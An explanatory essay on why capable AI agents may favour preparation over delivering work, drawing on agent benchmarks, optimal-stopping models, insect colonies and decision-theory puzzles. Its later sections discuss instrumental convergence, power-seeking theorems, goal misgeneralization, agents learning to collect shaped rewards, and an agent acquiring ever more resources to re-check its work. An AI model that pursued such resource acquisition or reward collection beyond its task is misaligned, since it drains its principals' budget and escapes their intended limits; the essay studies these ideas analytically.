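# Why capable agents favour preparation over finished work

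## What counts as preparation, as delivery and as too much preparation

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Like people, they can spend those steps on plans, notes and reading without producing what they were asked for. The AI Village is a project that gives several AI models a computer each and a common goal. In July 2025 its organizers asked the agents to design a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for open-ended work and to test themselves on it. The agents wrote task descriptions, scoring rubrics and classification schemes, according to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, a summary written by a language model. Ten days in, an organizer complained that they had "almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs".

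It is hard to judge whether that was too much preparation, because a written benchmark was half of what the organizers had asked for.

### Agents, scaffolds, trajectories and rewards

A large language model is an AI model that learns from huge amounts of text, and by itself it only returns more text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, carries it out with a tool (such as a web search, a command or a file edit), reads the result and plans again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from other models, so a model answering a single prompt does not count as an agent. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and loop. Some authors call part of this software a "harness", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,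 2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations during one attempt at a task. Most evidence about how agents prepare comes from trajectories. For example, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) sorted the actions in 143,209 of them in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*.

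In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it to train models on planning and tool use over many steps, often using an automatic check to score the results. This is one way a model could develop a habit of preparing that nobody intended.

### The same work can be either

The deliverable is the result a task is meant to produce, which whoever set the task wants for its own sake or for use outside the task. Preparatory work, such as reading, planning, organizing, building tools, or gaining skill or resources, helps the task only by making the deliverable more likely, better, or less demanding of time, money or other resources. Over-preparation is preparatory work that continues after its expected benefit to the deliverable no longer justifies the resources it takes from whoever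 set the task.

Whether work counts as preparation or delivery depends on the task. A test suite is preparation when a programmer writes it on the way to fixing a payment bug, but delivery when a client has ordered it ahead of a software migration. Coding benchmarks have to choose how to classify such work, and the choice can look arbitrary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) from 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python programming tasks, 61% of the edits beyond the graded, necessary ones were in test files. The benchmark's grader resets those files before scoring, so the tests add nothing to the agent's score. Yet they caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, against 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files, so a maintainer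 might well want them.

The AI Village documents are a similar case. A benchmark specification was a deliverable, so the agents can only be faulted for continuing to edit it once it was good enough to test with. The AI Village organizers offer such episodes as existence proofs and warn against treating them as controlled experiments.

### Would one more hour pay for itself?

If an agent opens thirty files before it edits one, we can't tell from the number of file reads in its log whether it prepared too much. The thirtieth file may have held the cause of the bug. Or the files may have looked promising, given what the agent had seen so far, and proved irrelevant, which is bad luck and no reason to read less next time. The agent prepared too much if it could have written the fix after the fifth file but read the other twenty-five instead.

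Another hour of preparation is too much if, given what the agent could have known at the time, it would add less value to the deliverable than it costs. Suppose a correct fix is worth $1,000 to a client, the agent's current guess has an 80% chance of being right, and an hour of reading costs $50, including the delay. If the hour would raise the chance to 88%, it adds $80 of expected value and the agent should read. If the next hour would raise it only to 90%, it adds $20, and reading on is over-preparation even if the agent happens to find something useful.

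The reasoning comes from work on when a program should stop computing and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, model an agent that must pick one of several options and can first buy evidence about them at a cost *c* per piece. Write μᵢ for the expected value of option *i*. Looking one step ahead, another piece of evidence is worth buying when

E[max μᵢ after the evidence] − max μᵢ now > *c*.

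They prove that whenever this one-step test favours continuing, the best policy continues too. The reverse does not hold, and following the test tends to mean stopping too early, because it often takes more than one piece of evidence to change a decision. An hour spent learning an unfamiliar tool may be worth nothing while five hours are worth a great deal. So the "one more hour" question is not enough by itself, and preparation should stop when no further amount of it, however long, can be expected to be worth the time it takes. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the exact version for computation, in which the value of each step includes the value of the later steps it makes possible. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison to agents that operate graphical interfaces, covering their tool use, evidence gathering and checking as well as their reasoning.

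Whether preparation is excessive depends partly on what else the agent could have done with the same budget. In *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production work, agents on one family of tasks used up their budget transcribing the whole source or making thumbnails over and over, and never started assembling the video. A transcript is useful to an editor, but making it left these agents unable to do the editing. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a smaller case. In five failed attempts at one bug, a coding agent repeatedly identified or made a one-line edit, then went back to reading the repository without testing the edit. In a later successful attempt, a test command supplied the deciding evidence. Running that command earlier would probably have been more useful than further reading.

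We can't define too much preparation by a ratio, such as the share of time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that goes on preparation. For people the share is already high. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) cites estimates that developers spend 52–70% of their time understanding existing code before they change it. The share can also barely change while the amount of preparation grows. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, from its lowest to its highest setting, the average run grew from 31 actions to 54, with almost 13 more actions of exploring and reading, but file reading only went from 23% of actions to 25%. They also compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other, and every pair differed measurably on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked. If quite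 different mixes of work do equally well, there is no single mix beyond which preparation becomes excessive.

Raw counts are little better. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that each model usually has a tipping point past which opening more files is associated with failure. But agents open more files when they are struggling, so the count may reflect the difficulty of the task. This can be very misleading. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found that each of 19 agents took longer on its failures than on its successes. When agents were compared on the same task, however, those that succeeded took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6). Logs don't show how good the deliverable would have been with less preparation, so finding out requires an experiment.

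### Things that resemble over-preparation

Overthinking is the concept closest to over-preparation. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines it as every reasoning step after the first correct answer, whether the extra steps merely waste computation or end in a wrong answer. In the five models that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Over-preparation differs in that it goes on while the deliverable is still missing. The two are harder to distinguish when an agent plans at length in its reasoning before acting, and some overthinking scores, such as the one in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), count both endless planning and giving up early.

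Unrequested additions are excess in the deliverable itself. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a task that asked for one new option in a file-writing routine. A 24-line patch passed the hidden tests, but a 32-line patch that also added an unrequested method and removed an existing setting failed them. Additions like these seem to have little to do with preparation. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded pieces of code to the steps that wrote them, and only 154 came from exploring, reproducing the bug or probing.

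The same marginal test applies to checking finished work, but the risk is smaller because the client still has something to use if the agent runs out of budget while checking. Checking can look just like preparation in a tally of actions. Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the last edit in 67% of runs at the highest effort setting, compared with 13% at the lowest.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separately defines three failures: repeating earlier steps without justification, carrying on after the task is complete, and stopping before it is. An agent in a loop may be repeating preparatory steps, but an over-preparing agent can do something new and plausible every time. Repetition doesn't prove that an agent is in a loop, either. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), step repetition occurred in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.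 Stopping too early and over-preparing both leave the deliverable unfinished, for opposite reasons, and fixing one can easily cause the other.

### Four hard cases

A physicist has spent two years building a detector and has not yet measured anything. If the task is to make the measurement, the detector is preparation, and two years is not excessive because no measurement is possible without one. The detector is a deliverable if other laboratories are going to use it. The marginal test becomes relevant only once the detector can resolve the effect and the physicist wants another year to halve the noise.

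Suppose a student spends an hour tidying lecture notes in the week before an exam. Tidying may well help them remember the material, so it can be real work. It is too much preparation if the next best use of the hour, probably practice questions, would have helped more. If the student simply likes having tidy notes, the hour counts as leisure rather than preparation.

An agent that reads a whole codebase to make a one-line fix may not be preparing too much, because a small fix can take a lot of understanding. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, though each needed at most ten changed lines in a single file and four needed only two lines. The best agent on each task always found the right file, but in ten of the twelve it misjudged where or how broadly to intervene, typically by patching a symptom and leaving the cause. In one task, a figure's resolution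 doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it. The agent rewrote four display files, but the correct fix was three lines in the saving code. More reading would have been valuable if it had corrected these misjudgements, but it is unclear whether it would have, and Mehtiyev and Assunção doubt that the agents failed because they took too few steps.

The last case is an agent with no instruction beyond "make progress". Strictly, an agent with no deliverable isn't preparing for anything, so it can't prepare too much. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested something close to this by putting ten models in simulated public offices, with budgets, staffing tables and pending decisions on file. Under open prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 97% of runs and produced a document or set themselves a task in 19%. A prompt to look at the files and see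 what needed doing changed little. That prompt does imply a deliverable, at least a list of what needs doing, so agents given it could to some extent be said to over-prepare. About a third of all exploratory steps were re-reads of files that only the agent itself could have changed. However, in a third of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and the set-up gave it no way to ask for one.

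### The hypothesis and its rivals

The main hypothesis is that capable agents, meaning those able to plan and carry out long tasks, gravitate toward preparation: they overrun the stopping point more often than they fall short of it. It may be false. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked explicitly for a summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something, but only half read the records, which is too little preparation by any standard. Where agents do prepare at length, there are five main candidates for the reason:

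- They prepare rationally. Knowledge and tools help with most goals, and what looks like excess to an observer mostly pays. Instrumental convergence is a broader thesis along these lines: agents with very different terminal goals (pursued for their own sake) would share many instrumental goals (pursued because they help to reach another goal), such as gaining resources and keeping options open.
- They value the means. Training may have instilled a proxy goal, one that mostly led to the same behaviour as the intended goal but can come apart from it later. If the training reward was correct and the agent still pursues the proxy competently in new situations, the failure is goal misgeneralization.
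- They avoid the hard part. People do this through present bias, which gives extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, and through productive procrastination, putting off the most important task by doing a useful but less important one. It is an open question whether anything in a language model corresponds to either.
- Training rewarded it. Developers sometimes add rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the final result, a practice called reward shaping, and an agent can learn to collect the intermediate ones.
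- The task invited it. Task framing covers everything about how a task is presented that leaves the model unchanged: wording, budget, deadline, success test, scaffold and memory. It includes the stopping rule, if there is one, that tells the agent when to end a phase of work.

Several of these explanations can hold for the same agent. The first is hard to judge because an agent that isn't penalised for taking time may be behaving rationally, given its rewards, while preparing more than is good for the client. A single trajectory will usually fit most of the explanations, so the useful evidence comes from changing one factor (the penalty for time, the usefulness of the tools, the difficulty of the final step, the training reward or the wording) and seeing whether the preparation changes too. Kozachek and Srivastava changed the wording while keeping the models fixed, and the share of runs that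 produced anything rose from 19% to 86% when the task was explicit. This strongly supports framing as an explanation in that setting, though most of their models were small or already old by late 2026. The result doesn't explain why the same models fell back on reading when the wording left them free to do something else.

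## How much preparation is optimal

An agent that spends three quarters of its time preparing may be doing what its client would want. Whether it is depends mostly on how fast preparation improves its work, how much time it has, and how likely it is to be stopped early. A few small models show how these factors trade off. Their numbers are made up, but their formulas are general, and we need something like them to judge whether an agent prepares too much.

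### Tools that save time on each use

Suppose a script takes 5 hours to write and saves 6 minutes each time someone runs it. Five hours is 300 minutes, so the script breaks even at the 50th run.

Usually nobody knows in advance how many times a script will be used, so the agent has to work with the expected number. If a job is equally likely to need the script 80 times or not at all, the expected number is 40, which is too few to justify writing it, and the agent should do the work by hand. A programmer can also count uses on later jobs, but an agent that keeps nothing between tasks can count only the uses within the current one, unless the client wants the script afterwards.

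### Preparation that raises the work rate steadily

Now suppose preparation makes all the later work faster. The agent has T hours, starts at a rate of one unit of output an hour, and after s hours of preparation works at a rate of 1 + as. Its output is

(1 + as)(T − s).

One more hour of preparation speeds up each remaining hour by a, which is worth a(T − s). It costs an hour of work at the current rate, 1 + as. The agent should stop preparing when the two are equal, at

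s = (T − 1/a)/2.

With 40 hours and a = 0.1, the optimal preparation time is 15 hours. The agent then works for the remaining 25 hours at 2.5 units an hour and produces 62.5 units, compared with 40 without preparation.

In this model, the optimal preparation time is never more than half the total, and it is zero for jobs of 1/a hours or less (10 here). Small errors in preparation time reduce output only slightly, since preparing for 10 hours or for 20 still gives 60 units. But after 30 hours of preparation, output falls to 40 units, the same as with no preparation.

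The same reasoning applies to any smooth learning curve without late jumps. With n hours left, the agent should keep preparing as long as another hour of preparation would raise its work rate by a fraction larger than 1/n. With 25 hours left, that hour has to make the agent more than 4% faster.

### Preparation that compounds

Sometimes each improvement makes the next one easier, as when a team trains people who can then train others. The work rate after s hours is then e^(gs), and output is

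e^(gs)(T − s).

Each hour of preparation now raises the rate by the same fraction, g, so by the rule, the agent should stop preparing when g equals 1/(T − s). The best time to switch is therefore 1/g hours before the deadline, however far away the deadline is. With 40 hours and g = 0.1, the agent should prepare for 30 hours and deliver for 10, which gives about 201 units. Switching at hour 20 gives about 148 units and switching at hour 38 gives about 89, so switching eight hours late loses about twice as much output as switching ten hours early.

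The agent is right to have produced nothing by hour 29, so changing the deadline is a better check on its preparation than looking at its output at that point. If the client cuts the job from 40 hours to 35, a rational agent should prepare for five fewer hours under the compounding model and two and a half fewer under the steady one. An agent that still prepares for 30 hours isn't following either model.

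Clients mostly want one fixed thing, though, rather than as many units as possible. Suppose the job would take W hours at the agent's starting speed and the aim is to finish as soon as possible. After s hours of preparation, the job will take We^(−gs) hours, and another hour of preparation is worthwhile if it shortens the job by more than an hour. With compounding gains, this again means preparing until the job would take 1/g hours. At g = 0.1, the agent should prepare for about 30 hours before a 200-hour job, which then takes 10 hours. For a 20-hour job, it should prepare for about 7 hours, and it finishes after 17 hours in total instead of 20. If the job would take 10 hours or less, the agent should start without preparing.

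### Insect colonies face the same choice

Many wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees live in colonies that last one season. A queen founds the colony in spring and her workers forage for it, but only the males and young queens (biologists call both "sexuals") carry its genes into the next year. Raising workers is therefore preparation, and raising sexuals is the finished work. In the 1970s Macevicz and Oster worked out that a colony produces the most sexuals by the end of the season if it raises only workers until about one generation before the end, and then only sexuals.

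Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, put this model into daily steps. W is the number of workers, S the number of sexuals, q the fraction of workers that survive the day, c the number of brood cells each worker can provision, and u the share of that effort that goes to sexuals:

W tomorrow = qW + (1 − u)cW

S tomorrow = S + ucW

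For *Lasioglossum malachurum*, the best-studied social sweat bee in Europe, they estimate q = 0.95, c = 0.15 and a season of 50 foraging days. A colony that raises only workers then grows by 10% a day, close to the g of 0.1 above. With these values, the two equations put the best switch about 8 days before the end of the season. This is a little later than in the simple model, which puts it 10 days before the end, because workers die during the delivery phase and nothing replaces them.

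The sharp switch depends on constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling the effort always doubles the result. *Optimal time-energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same colony model, states this assumption explicitly. Under it, whichever use of effort is better at a given time should get all of the effort. If returns diminish instead, it can be best to do some of both.

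The field evidence is mixed. Macevicz and Oster thought the observations available to them agreed with the model. But other biologists have since reported wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees that shift gradually, raising workers and sexuals at the same time for a while. In daily observations of five *L. malachurum* colonies near Würzburg, the overlap lasted about 11 days. The usual explanation has been that colonies hedge against a season that might end early.

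### When the work may be cut off

An agent can lose its chance to deliver too, because the client cancels, the budget runs out or a process crashes. Let h be the rate of interruption, so that the chance of still being at work after t hours is e^(−ht), and suppose the client keeps whatever the agent delivered before the interruption. If the agent switches at hour s, its expected output is

e^(gs) · (e^(−hs) − e^(−hT))/h.

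Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that delivery should begin

(1/h) · ln(g/(g − h))

hours before the deadline. With g = 0.1 and h = 0.05 that is 13.9 hours instead of 10. As h approaches g the lead time grows without limit, and if h is at least as large as g the agent should start delivering at once.

For a 40-hour job, the models give these outputs:

| Hours of preparation | Steady gains (a = 0.1) | Compounding gains (g = 0.1) | Compounding gains, interruption rate 0.05 (expected) |
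|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| 10 | 60 | 82 | 26 |
| 15 | 62.5 | 112 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 148 | 34 |
| 26 | 50 | 188 | 37 |
| 30 | 40 | 201 | 35 |
| 35 | 22.5 | 166 | 25 |
| 38 | 10 | 89 | 13 |

The last column changes little near its maximum. An agent that ignores the risk and switches at hour 30 loses only about 5% of its expected output. But even on the best schedule, there is a 73% chance that the interruption comes before the agent has delivered anything. That schedule has the highest average only because the remaining runs produce so much. A client who needs output from this particular run would want delivery to start much earlier.

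Natural selection is closer to this second client. When every colony in a population has the same good and bad years, long-run success depends on the geometric mean of yearly output, which falls to zero if a single year produces no sexuals. Mitesser and colleagues used this measure to find the best schedule when the length of the season varies. More variation made the best switch earlier, as a higher h does in the simple model. A single sharp switch was still best under moderate variation. It leaves a stretch of pure delivery at the end, so a season that stops somewhat early still yields some sexuals. Mixing was worthwhile only when the variation was large. In one version, where every season length within a range was equally likely, a single switch was still best when the range extended 10 days either side of the average, but not when it extended 15.

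Hedging probably doesn't explain the Würzburg bees. From decades of temperature and flowering records, Mitesser and colleagues estimate that the season there varies with a standard deviation of about 5 days. With that much variation, hedging would produce an overlap of under 5 days or none, depending on the shape of the distribution, but the bees' overlap lasted 11 days. They suspect other causes: each worker may get less done as the colony grows, the queen can lay only so many eggs, and some workers may be trying to reproduce at the colony's expense.

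Diminishing returns are the most relevant of these to other kinds of agent. The fifth hour of reading in a day may well be worth less than the first. If so, an agent that alternates between reading and drafting could do better than one that finishes all its reading before it drafts, and alternating would not be a sign of confusion.

### When there is no deadline

Without a deadline, the compounding model breaks down. With a growth rate of g, an interruption rate of h and no other limit, the expected output from switching at hour s is e^((g−h)s)/h. The agent should switch now if g is less than h, but if g is greater, waiting another hour always looks better. With g = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the expected output is 20 units from switching now, about 54 from waiting 20 hours, and nearly 3,000 from waiting 100 hours, although the agent has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. An agent that follows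 this reasoning at every step never switches, so it delivers nothing.

The philosopher John Pollock posed the same problem in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine improves forever. Whatever day we choose to drink it, the next would have been better, but if we keep waiting we never drink it at all.

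*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a family of such puzzles. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Every evening, before the man has collected his days in Heaven, God offers the deal again and he accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Each deal is good on its own, but he is wrong to judge it without considering which later deals he will accept.

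Knowing about the later choices isn't always enough. In a harder case from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from Eden. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. If she decides piece by piece, and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she is then expelled.

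The proposed remedy is for Eve to bind herself. If she can irrevocably commit to stopping after the first million pieces, she stays in the garden and still gets a lot of apple. A resolution that she is free to revise doesn't help, because the reasons for taking one more piece will be just as good after the millionth. The commitment also has to be very firm. If she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she is certain to give in infinitely often over an endless series. For an AI agent, this is a reason to prefer a limit enforced by the scaffold over a written instruction that the agent can reinterpret partway through a task.

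Arntzenius and colleagues also use binding to defend standard decision theory. They hold that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it befalls only agents who can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this principle has surprising consequences in other debates and should be rejected. The dispute hardly matters for preparation, because both sides agree that the unbound agent ends badly, and a client would rather have an agent that can commit to a date.

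Binding doesn't determine which date to fix. Eve has no best number of pieces to eat, just as the wine has no best day to drink it. If the value of waiting has a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest choosing an option close to it. Suppose a report's value after s hours of preparation approaches its maximum as 1 − e^(−gs). With g = 0.1, 46 hours brings it to 99% of the maximum, which is surely good enough. If there is no ceiling, any threshold is arbitrary, but choosing one is still better than never stopping.

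### Leaving the job to a successor

Work on AI systems that can rewrite themselves has found a stranger version, in which waiting doesn't improve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2013 as the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a simple form of it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or will have found an argument that the button gets pressed anyway, so there is no harm in waiting. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is never pressed.

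The problem comes from how far the agent trusts its successors. Fallenstein and Soares model an agent that acts on formal proofs. If it accepts as true whatever a successor with the same axioms can prove, it can turn the argument for waiting into a valid proof. But such axioms are inconsistent, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. If the agent uses ordinary set theory instead, it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it presses the button. For the same reason, it can't approve even obviously safe changes to itself.

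One partial solution gives each successor slightly weaker axioms than the last, so the chain of trust must end. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Another partial solution allows an endless chain, but the agent discounts later rewards and trusts its successors only on a restricted class of claims, roughly those that could be checked one moment at a time.

The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that probabilities don't remove the problem. Every agent in the chain can be certain that it or a later agent will press the button, and these beliefs can all be consistent, yet no agent presses it. One commenter compared this to a recursion without a base case, because every agent hands the job on and nothing in the argument guarantees that this ends. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown,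 the button gets pressed. Another commenter found it hard to take failures in infinite situations seriously.

That doubt seems right about the button problem itself. If there is any chance that the next step won't come, pressing now is strictly better than waiting. The wine problem, by contrast, remains at any interruption rate below g. A milder, finite version of the button problem could arise in agents that work over many sessions, if each session leaves the report to the next without checking how many remain.

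So far, the theory provides little practical guidance for such agents. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a workshop on self-trusting agents, lists two designs that avoid both the paradox and the excessive caution. Neither was satisfactory, because one had to rewrite itself at every step and the other could trust itself about only some of its goals. The same summary describes an agent that proves a difficult result, writes it in a notebook, and a week later can't rely on the note, because that would require trusting its own proofs in general. Language-model agents don't act on formal proofs, so they don't face the problem in this form. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, says that theorems about agents trusting their successors are still far from guiding practice.

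### What real tasks break

The models' most important assumption is that the agent knows g. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 on a 40-hour job. An agent that knows this will produce 201 units. One that believes the rate is 0.5 will prepare until two hours before the deadline and produce 89. One that believes it is 0.02 won't prepare at all and will produce 40. If the true rate is 0.02 and the agent believes it is 0.1, it will prepare for 30 hours and produce 18 units, when it could have produced 40 by starting immediately.

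Early experience doesn't show whether the gains from preparation are steady or compounding. After one hour of preparation, an agent with steady gains is 10% faster and one with compounding gains is 10.5% faster, a difference hardly anyone could measure. Yet the first should prepare for 15 hours and the second for 30. An agent that wrongly guesses compounding produces 40 units, the same as with no preparation. An agent that wrongly guesses steady produces 112 instead of 201. By hour 10 the work rates are 2.0 for steady gains and 2.7 for compounding gains, but the agent will only notice which it has if it tries some of the actual work.

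In the compounding case, spending hour 10 on a trial delivery reduces the final output by about 8%, a small loss compared with those from most of these mistakes. The trial has no benefit in the models because they omit anything the agent might learn by delivering. In real tasks, a first draft often shows which reading was needed, and a failing test can reveal more about a bug than another hour with the code (as in the one-line edit from *SWE-Trail*). So there is a good case for an early attempt even when g is high and most of the preparation remains.

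The agent may not know T or h either. A person usually has some idea of when the client will lose patience, but a language-model agent may be unable to see how much of its budget remains. If its training did not penalize extra steps, it may also have done little to teach the agent to act as though the budget were finite. Present bias can also distort the timing, in a different way from discounting the future at a steady rate.

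Finally, in the models the agent can hand over its output in units, so it still delivers something if it starts late. But half a software patch is usually worth nothing. An agent that begins a ten-hour job with exactly ten hours left will miss the deadline if the job takes eleven. The less certain the agent is about how long delivery will take, the earlier it should start.

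## Whether instrumental convergence predicts over-preparation

The instrumental convergence argument is meant to predict what agents will do whatever their job is. If it is right, we have a general reason to expect capable agents to gather knowledge, tools and resources. It is much less clear that we should expect them to gather too much, because an agent that knows its job can work out roughly how much preparation the job needs.

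### The argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, whatever its designers had built it to do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form. He lists five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek: survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and more resources. The argument has three premises:

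1. Ability, resources and open options make most goals easier to achieve, in a wide range of situations.
2. Capable agents can see this.
3. Agents that see it will act on it.

So capable agents will tend to seek ability, resources and open options, even if we know nothing about their goals.

The first premise is plausible for any goal that extends some way into the future. The third needs qualification, as Bostrom notes. An agent might prefer to have less knowledge if acquiring it takes time and effort, and may have little need for its own expertise if it has reliable expert advice. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

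The second premise is Bostrom's expectation that more intelligent agents will be better at recognising what would help them. Such agents are presumably also better at recognising when a tool isn't worth building. This suggests that capable agents will choose their preparation well, which will sometimes mean doing less of it.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. In a small example of the idea, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for good. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can reach any one of three other end states. Suppose we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so an agent that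 doesn't mind how long it takes to get there goes right with probability 3/4.

An impatient agent goes right less often. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the three end states on the right are *k* steps further away than the one on the left, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. The agent goes right if γᵏ times the best reward on the right exceeds the reward on the left, which has probability

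(3/4)γᵏ.

With γ = 0.9, the agent goes right 68% of the time if the detour takes one extra step, but only 49% of the time if it takes four. The agent does tend to keep its options open, but a modest delay can cancel that tendency.

The theorem covers much larger environments than this one, under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, the agent can see which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.
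- The agent follows an optimal policy, so it makes no mistakes.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens only on the way to its final situation matters.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that we can turn the smaller set into part of the larger one by swapping the labels of some pairs of states. The outcomes in these two sets must also share no states with any other outcome that could be best.

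If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the theorem guarantees that at least as many of these shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The rewards don't have to be independent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many ways of making decisions, including ones that aren't optimal.

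The agent in the example knows its own rewards. It goes right because the end state it wants is there, and it walks through the junction and stops at that end state. The example therefore doesn't prove that agents like to keep their options open. The figure of three in four describes what we should expect if we don't know the rewards. Turner and colleagues' theorem predicts where such agents tend to end up, but they warn that it doesn't predict which actions the agents will take to get there.

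They also give a case in which gaining power is a detour. They define a state's power as, roughly, the best reward the agent could obtain from there, averaged over possible reward functions. Going north leads to a state with power 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final outcomes. Going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent that wants one of the two shared outcomes has no reason to visit the more powerful state on the way.

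Open options are more valuable to an agent that doesn't yet know what its client wants. Suppose the agent will find out before it has to choose, and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Having *n* end states to choose from is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.50 for one, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. If securing each extra option reduces the reward by 0.06, the agent should stop at three. Uncertainty about the goal can justify a good deal of preparation, but each further option adds less than the last.

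### What would have to be added

Instrumental convergence predicts only as much preparation as the agent's own goal justifies, and the agent at the fork still goes on to an end state. We need at least one further assumption to predict over-preparation.

Three things could cause an agent to over-prepare, and none of them follows from instrumental convergence. If there is no deadline, waiting can look better forever, as with Pollock's wine. The agent may also overestimate what it will gain from preparing, though it could equally underestimate this and prepare too little. Or it may have come to value the means for their own sake, like the game-playing agents that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

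The remaining possibility is that the agent can always become more certain that it has achieved its goal. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each test is worth much less than the last, but if testing has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

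If each test has any cost at all, an agent should eventually stop testing its work. Suppose a correct job is worth $1,000, there is a 1% chance of an undetected error, and each test catches and fixes 90% of whatever errors remain. The first test is worth $9, the second 90 cents and the third 9 cents. The agent should run one test if each costs a dollar, and six if each costs a thousandth of a cent. When the cost is very small, the agent may therefore stop later than anyone expected.

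The paperclip agent makes its paperclips before it starts checking. An agent that could submit its work only once would do all its checking beforehand, and so would over-prepare for the same reason. This also seems the most plausible way for a rational agent to over-prepare, since delay may harm the client in ways that the agent's goal leaves out. But the problem then comes from that omission. Instrumental convergence explains only what the agent does with its time when its goal gives it no reason to hurry.

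### Do random goals favour preparation?

Philosophers have also questioned whether the argument establishes even the weaker prediction. Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow separates the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

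Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigning probabilities to her possible desires in a way that favours no outcome over any other. For any two actions in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. When she has more than two options or faces a series of choices, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her desires, and actions that allow her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The bias against chance may count against self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what she will do once her abilities have changed.

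The bias towards later choices is the one most relevant to preparation. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She takes her favourite when it comes up, on average about halfway through. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten, and someone who saw only that day might wrongly conclude that she was putting the decision off.

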